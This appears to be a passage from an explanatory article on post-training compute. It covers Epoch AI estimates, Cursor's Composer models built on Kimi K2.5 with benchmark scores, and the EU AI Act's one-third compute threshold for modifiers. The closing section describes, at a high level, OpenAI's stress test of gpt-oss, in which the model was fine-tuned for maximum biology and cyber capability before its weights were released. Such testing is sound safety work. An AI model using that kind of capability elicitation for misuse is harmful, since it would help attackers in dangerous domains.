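According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training until around September 2024. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then made it worthwhile to spend more on post-training. Epoch AI's central estimate is that such training has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. At that rate, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training spending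 would rise from 1% to 10% of pretraining spending without increasing in dollars.

Developers did increase post-training compute, though. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, a 1% share of training compute would reach 100% in eight months, so Epoch AI expected the pace to last little more than a year. It also concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more post-training into a smaller model. These are outside estimates from September 2025, and they cover all post-training, most of which isn't aimed at a single domain.

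### Composer, a specialist that outgrew its base

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, offers a clearer case of specialisation. (The tool became Grok Build at the end of November 2026, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes the company's coding model, which is based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

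Cursor first continued pretraining on a mix that was mostly code, ending with a short round of SFT. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in copies of the environment where its customers work. In a trial on a smaller Qwen model, versions with more continued pretraining had a lower loss on code and later earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning.

The technical report's main text doesn't state how much compute this took. Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the total came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base, a share of about 300%. The next version, Composer 2.5, uses the same base model, and Cursor's product page, *Composer*, puts additional training at 85%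 of the total, a share of about 570%.

In the table, scores in brackets are those Moonshot reported for its own model, Kimi. Kimi's other scores come from Cursor's tests. Cursor changed its benchmark between versions, so the first two rows aren't comparable with each other.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0% | 61.3% | – |
| CursorBench 3.1 | – | 52.2% | 63.2% |
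| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% (50.8%) | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% (73.0%) | 73.7% | 79.8% |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers, Composer 2 scored 25 points above its base. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repairs in several programming languages, it scored less than one point above the figure Moonshot had reported. CursorBench is closer to what customers ask for, with vague requests and large changes to the code. But Composer, unlike Kimi, was trained with Cursor's tools, so some of the 25 points reflect familiarity with them.

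Composer 2 took four times the total compute of Kimi K2.5. For coding, specialisation was the better use of that compute only if its compute-equivalent gain was above 4 (above 6.7 for Composer 2.5). We can't check this because nobody has trained Kimi without the specialisation on that much compute.

Cursor reports that the average score and the score for the best of several attempts both rose during reinforcement learning. It takes this as a sign that the model learned to solve new problems instead of only becoming more reliable. This is much more plausible with this much training than it would be with a thousand examples.

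Composer 2 was competitive with the best general models of early 2026. On CursorBench, it scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9%), and it was cheaper to run than either. In *Composer 2.5*, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, instead of building on another company's base model.

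### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to, among other things, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model might count as a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out how the Commission interprets these duties.

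According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, which has included fines since August 2026.

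The rule applies only to developers who modify another provider's model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. Codex and Minerva would therefore be exempt today, since OpenAI and Google trained their own base models. The table still compares the shares with the threshold.

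| Model | Compute share | Compared with one third | Trained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-12B | 33% | At the threshold | Original developer |
| Minerva 8B | 21% | Below | Original developer |
| Minerva 540B | 3.3% | A tenth | Original developer |
| s1 | 0.00013% | About 1/250,000 | Outside researchers |
| Composer 2 | about 300% | 9 times | Outside company |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | 17 times | Outside company |

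Whether Codex's fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute depends on how the compute is counted. By token count it used exactly a third, which is not over the threshold, but by Chen and colleagues' higher estimate it used well over a third. The threshold would probably not apply to this model anyway, because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only above 10²³ operations, and GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version took 2.3 × 10²² to train.

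By Cursor's own figures, both versions of Composer are far above the threshold. Whether the company has a provider's duties also depends on whether a coding model counts as general-purpose and whether Cursor supplies it in the EU. The rules also cover models that reach users as part of an application.

The threshold spares the great majority of people who fine-tune models, as the Commission intended, but it is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. The s1 team nearly doubled a model's AIME score with a 250,000th of the compute that would have made the team a provider. The threshold also rises with the base model's pretraining compute. The 500 billion tokens that Meta added to make Code Llama equalled 25% of Llama 2's pretraining tokens, but would be only 3% of Llama 3's.

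### Testing what others could do with open weights

If small modifications can matter and the rules don't cover the people who make them, the original developer has to anticipate them before releasing a model's weights. OpenAI tried this before its August 2025 release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its researchers simulated a well-equipped attacker by fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, where they were most worried about misuse.

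The fine-tuned model generally remained weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. It was at most slightly stronger than the open-weight models that others had already released. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to go ahead.

This kind of test is much more informative than testing the released model alone, which would miss any ability that fine-tuning can bring out. But it estimates the worst case from the best that one team could do at the time. Later attackers can use better methods and stronger teacher models on the same weights, which OpenAI can't take back.
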